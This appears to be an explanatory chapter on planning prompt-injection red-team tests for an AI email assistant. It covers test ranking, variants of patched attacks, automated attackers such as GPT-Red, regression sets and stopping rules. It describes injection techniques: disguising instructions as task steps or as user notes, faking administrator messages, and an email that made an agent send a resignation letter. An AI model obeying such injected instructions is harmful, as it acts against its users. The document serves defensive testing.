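By the first week of February 2027, the email assistant's team has rewritten most of its threat model but tested little of what the new version relies on. Classifier 1.3 has just gone in. The list of permitted recipients is all that stops the assistant from emailing files to strangers. The approval screen now asks less often and names the file and the recipient, but nobody has watched users respond to it. The team has 12 days of a tester's time before the next release, which is too little to test everything. (All figures for the email assistant are illustrative.)

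The changed records suggest four groups of things to test:

- The repaired defence. Classifier 1.3 has so far faced only the old attacks.
- Variants of the successful attack. An attacker could use the same disguise in new words, in another language or in a calendar invitation.
- Other defences that rest on the same basis. These are the scanner for shared documents and the model's trained resistance.
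- Defences that have just become load-bearing. These are user approval and the recipient list.

One session can cover several of these. Whoever attacks classifier 1.3 can also try variants and paste each successful wording into a shared document to test the scanner. That leaves four tests to put in order.

### Ranking the tests

A rough score is enough to compare them:

score = chance that the assumption is wrong × loss if it is wrong ÷ days needed to test it

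The loss is on an arbitrary scale, where 100 means that a stranger can obtain any file the user can read.

| Assumption | Chance wrong | Loss | Days | Score | What a bad result would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient list has no gaps | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 5.0 | The team stops all sending until it closes the gap |
| Users refuse most dangerous requests | 0.5 | 40 | 4 | 5.0 | The assistant may no longer attach files by itself |
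| The model resists most injections that reach it | 0.7 | 40 | 10 | 2.8 | Nothing |
| Classifier 1.3 misses fewer new attacks than 1.2 | 0.6 | 10 | 3 | 2.0 | The team looks for a different classifier |

The classifier is last in the testing order, although it is the defence that failed and the one everybody is talking about. The team has already planned for it to miss about 7% of adaptive attempts, which is the rate it would still have if the repair achieved nothing.

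The recipient list ties for first even though the team is fairly sure it works. The threat of files going to strangers (T-07) counts as prevented only while the list works, so one gap would make the worst loss on the scale possible again. The test also takes only two days. A nightly check already tries every sending route the team knows about, so the tester can spend both days looking for routes the team doesn't know about.

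The team drops the test of how well the model resists malicious instructions, even though that resistance is the assumption most likely to be wrong. The design already assumes that a stranger's email may control what the assistant writes and requests. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly says that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. To check that the test is unnecessary, the team writes down what it would do if the model obeyed 30% of such instructions, and what it would do at 90%. In both cases it would keep the recipient list and the approval screen, so ten days of testing would produce a more precise number without changing the team's decision. The team should restore the test if it ever wants to relax a control because the model has improved, for example by dropping approval for messages to colleagues.

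Asking what a bad result would change can also show that a repair is quicker than a test. Testing whether data could leak through outside images might take three days, while blocking the images, which the team already plans to do, takes half a day.

### How much the guesses matter

Nobody measured the chances and losses in the table. The team can see whether this matters by changing them.

If any single guess is wrong by a factor of two, the classifier still ranks below both the recipient list and user approval. Even if the team were certain that the repair had failed, the classifier's score would only rise to 3.3. Two guesses would have to be wrong to change the order. For example, if the loss from user approval were 20 instead of 40 and the loss from the classifier were 20 instead of 10, user approval would score 2.5 and the classifier 4.0.

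The recipient list's rank is the least certain, because people find it hard to tell a 10% chance of a gap from a 2% chance. At 2%, the list would score 1.0 and come last. It stays ahead of the classifier as long as the chance is above 4%, which seems likely for a new control that nobody has attacked, because two of the safeguards that EchoLeak beat in Microsoft's Copilot were fixed rules with gaps in them.

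The score also assumes that the test would find the fault. A test of user approval almost certainly would, because a high approval rate is easy to see. Two days of looking for unknown sending routes might find an existing gap only 70% of the time, which lowers the list's score to 3.5. The list still scores higher than the classifier. The team tests the list first anyway, because the test is shorter and a gap would be an emergency.

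With inputs this rough, a score of 5.0 is not meaningfully better than one of 4.5. The ranking is good for deciding what to test now, what to test later and what to leave out. Having two people fill in the table separately also helps find disagreements. If one puts the chance of a gap at 1% and the other at 20%, they probably have different ideas of what the mail server checks.

### Variants of earlier attacks in ordinary software

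The history of ordinary software gives the team a good reason to keep investigating the successful attack even after classifier 1.3 blocks it.

Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Stone (2022) examined the 18 zero-days that came to light between January and 15 June 2022 and found that at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. For all of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or 41%, compared with 25% in 2020. Eight of the 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in the previous two years.

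Individual cases show how repairs fall short. The patch for one Windows flaw blocked the path that the sample attack took but left the underlying fault, which attackers then reached by another path. A fix in Apple's iOS checked that a size was not too large but did not check that it was not too small. In WebKit, Safari's browser engine, developers fixed a flaw in 2013, a change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were using the flaw in 2022.

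Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, attributes the pattern to attackers choosing the easiest route. Adapting an old attack usually takes less work than finding a new flaw.

These figures cover only detected zero-days, and Google acknowledges that the share of variants may have risen partly because defenders got better at recognising them. The figures also concern software flaws, not language models. But rewording an email takes far less effort than adapting a software exploit, so variants are probably at least as attractive to someone attacking an AI application.

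Google calls a patch complete only if it is correct, meaning that nobody can still exploit the flaw, and comprehensive, meaning that it covers every place where the flaw occurs. Blocking 14 known messages meets neither condition. A correct patch would stop the disguise however the attacker words it, and a comprehensive one would also cover attachments and shared documents. Stone recommends finding the root cause, searching for similar flaws elsewhere and checking the proposed patch against the root cause before release. For that final check, the email team can ask the original tester, who knows the trick best, to spend an hour on the new version while the developers can still change it.

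### Counting techniques instead of attacks

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment in which 50 successful messages from a tester were less useful than five.

They compared two published tools, RL-Hammer and one introduced in *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), that train a language model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one works. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies on 40 different tasks, using three attacks that neither had seen. They later repeated the procedure with a tool of their own.

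| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks collected | Tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 69% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| RL-Hammer | 33% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| PIPETTE's own tool | 71% | 8,299 | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

The gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer is eight tasks. Two equally robust models, each hijacked in 37.5% of tasks on average, would differ by eight or more about 8% of the time, so chance could explain the gap. He et al. also tried another model and another retraining method. PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but outside the one in the table the differences were only one or two tasks. They also deliberately chose 40 tasks that were hard to defend, ones that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected model, because attacking all 420 available tasks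 could have taken more than 200,000 runs for each defence.

They attribute this to the tools repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward by using that trick on task after task. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker satisfied such a check by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

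To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring techniques. They then scored how well the techniques found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. For PISmith and RL-Hammer, this score stopped rising early in the run, although the tools kept finding successful attacks. PIPETTE's own tool gets an extra reward for a working attack that the known techniques do not explain, and its score ended much higher.

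The table shows that this tool collected the most attacks and produced the strongest defence in all four comparisons, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied. The evidence that repetition is the cause is still incomplete, because the collections differed in other ways, nobody has compared the automated ratings with human judgements, and He and colleagues say they have not shown that low variety is the only cause.

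The email team can apply the idea by hand. Someone sorts the 12 messages that the old classifier read in full and passed, and finds only two techniques. Nine messages present the instruction as a routine step in the user's task, and three disguise it as a note the user wrote earlier. The team should therefore record "12 misses, two techniques" in the log, and credit the next tester for finding a third technique rather than a thirteenth message.

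### What automated attackers add

The most powerful published automated attacker is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe its training as a game that repeats these steps:

1. The training software picks a task, a model to attack and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside server.
2. It chooses one place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as the body of an email or a search result.
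3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the target, reads what happened and revises it.
4. It submits a final version. Automatic checks reject the attack if it changes anything an outsider could not reach.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The target earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.

GPT-Red and its targets both learn from each round, so GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks as the targets improve. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, much as the tools in the PIPETTE study did. OpenAI's researchers addressed this by training it against many targets with different weaknesses. The training run used about as much computing power as OpenAI's largest runs of this type for its ordinary models.

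OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement (July 2026) compares the attacker with people on a replica of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, and the human participants did so in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The price attack used faked details to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

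OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, but part of its advantage comes from practising on the target, which anyone can do. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a general model without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human participants when it wrote a single attack and did considerably better when it could try its attacks on the target first.

The success of follow-up attacks also depends on which session diagnoses the failure and which writes the next attack. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested three arrangements in simulated business tasks in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. When a separate session of the model did both, 57.3% of attacks eventually succeeded. The success rate was 63.2% when the attacked session explained why it had resisted and a separate session wrote the next attack. It fell to 46.2% when the attacked session also wrote the next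 attack, partly because it often refused.

The email team could use the best of these arrangements on its assistant. The team would have to record that the attacker had inside information, since no outsider can ask the assistant's own session why an attack failed. A success would show that the attack exists, but would not by itself refute a claim about what outsiders can do. The arrangement would not help against the classifier, which gives a verdict without any reasoning to learn from.

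### Where human testers still matter

People set GPT-Red's goal and choose where it attacks from. It can improve the wording of an email, but it does not search for overlooked ways to send data. Wallace and colleagues say that their comparison does not show GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it does not consider. They add that it has had less training on attacks that use images or unfold over several turns.

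The two tests at the top of the email team's ranking both need people. To test the recipient list, somebody has to read the mail server's settings and imagine what its administrators overlooked. To test user approval, the team has to observe users, for example by planting one dangerous request among harmless ones, as Anthropic did. An automated attacker can write the dangerous request, but it cannot show whether a tired employee would approve it.

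The team uses both software and a human tester on the classifier. The software rewrites messages overnight, and in the morning the tester sorts the successful ones by technique, discards repeats and chooses what to try next. People also need to check the scoring, because an attacker that learns from a faulty judge will get better at fooling the judge.

### Regression sets and overfitting

A regression set is a collection of past successful attacks that the team reruns after every change. For the email assistant, it begins with the 14 messages from the adaptive test. Running them takes minutes, so software can do it whenever the developers change the classifier or the provider updates the model. This is worthwhile because a later change can remove an old fix unnoticed, as happened in WebKit, and the old attack then works again.

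A failure on the regression set is strong evidence that something has broken, but a pass is much weaker evidence that nothing has. A pass also becomes weaker evidence over time, because developers adjust the classifier until the failures disappear. The classifier may then overfit, learning to recognise those 14 messages and little else. Wallace and colleagues give overfitting as a reason for building an automated attacker, since models trained on a limited set of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in it.

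The usual protection against overfitting is to withhold some attacks from the developers. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also excluded whole kinds of task, including agentic coding, from training. On these held-out tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. By contrast, OpenAI's announcement says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which come from the user's side of the conversation. The held-out attacks were harder by design, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 0.05% figure comes from tests against the same attacker that supplied the training attacks. The testing firm that Anthropic hired used different attacks, hidden in outside content, and succeeded far more often.

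The email team should split its set by technique, because a hidden message that uses the same trick as a visible one adds little to the test. It shows the developers the nine messages disguised as routine steps and keeps back the three disguised as the user's own notes. If classifier 1.3 blocks all nine but misses the three, the repair was too narrow. Three messages is a small sample, so the tester should write more in the same style. The hidden messages also become less useful each time the team uses them to choose between versions. If it tries ten versions of the classifier and releases the one that does best on the hidden messages, it has in effect trained on them. After each adaptive test, the team can give the developers the old hidden messages and hold back some of the new ones.

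The set also needs ordinary mail, or a classifier that blocks everything would pass. In the PIPETTE study, retraining a second model by one common method cut the share of harmless tasks it completed from 40% to about 16%. The retrained models were also hijacked in fewer of the hard tasks, but that may be partly because they did less overall.

### Assumptions that nobody has listed

The ranking can only contain assumptions that the team has thought of, so it can miss attacks like one that OpenAI found in 2025. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how an automated attacker planted an email in the inbox of someone who used Atlas, the company's AI browser. When the user later asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, Atlas read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive.

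The email assistant's threat model has no entry for a resignation letter sent to the chief executive. The chief executive would be a permitted recipient, but the threat about permitted recipients (T-12) covers files and phishing links, and the letter contains neither. The team had assumed, without noticing, that a message to a permitted recipient could do harm only if it contained one of these. No test of the four ranked assumptions was designed to reveal this assumption.

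The team therefore sets aside nine of its 12 days for testing the recipient list, user approval and the classifier, and keeps the remaining three for open-ended testing. In those three days, someone who has not read the threat model tries to make the assistant do anything that would upset a user. For each success, the team then identifies which assumption failed and checks whether it was on its list of assumptions. If it wasn't, the team records it and looks for others like it.

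No study in this area establishes what share of the time to reserve for open-ended testing, and a quarter is only a judgement. If most of the successful attacks break unlisted assumptions, the list is poor and open-ended testing should get more days in the next round. It can get fewer if two different people find nothing new, since one person alone may simply have run out of ideas.

### When to stop

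Without a stopping rule agreed in advance, testers tend to stop when they find something dramatic or when the money runs out. The right rule depends on what the test is for.

A test that estimates a rate needs a fixed number of attempts, for the same statistical reasons as the first adaptive test. The team can stop early only if the remaining attempts could not change the decision. Suppose the team will let the assistant keep attaching files by itself if at least 20 of 40 participants refuse the dangerous request. Once 21 have approved it, the team can end the test, because at most 19 could refuse.

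A team can stop searching for gaps in the recipient list once it finds a serious one, because fixing that gap then matters more than counting the others. The team resumes the search after the fix, because finding one gap makes it more likely that others exist.

An open-ended search should stop when it no longer finds new techniques. New successes are a poor guide, because PISmith and RL-Hammer kept succeeding long after they had stopped finding new techniques. However, one tester or tool can run out of ideas while other attacks remain possible. In the same study, PIPETTE's tool kept finding techniques after the other two had levelled off. When a search stops producing new techniques, the team should therefore change the tester or the tool once before ending it.

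Each result also changes the ranking. If a gap in the recipient list had a 10% chance of existing and the test had a 70% chance of finding it, a clean result lowers the chance to about 3%. The list's score falls from 5.0 to 1.6, and the classifier moves ahead of it. The list should return to the top as soon as the assistant gains a new way to send data, because the earlier test could not have covered that route.
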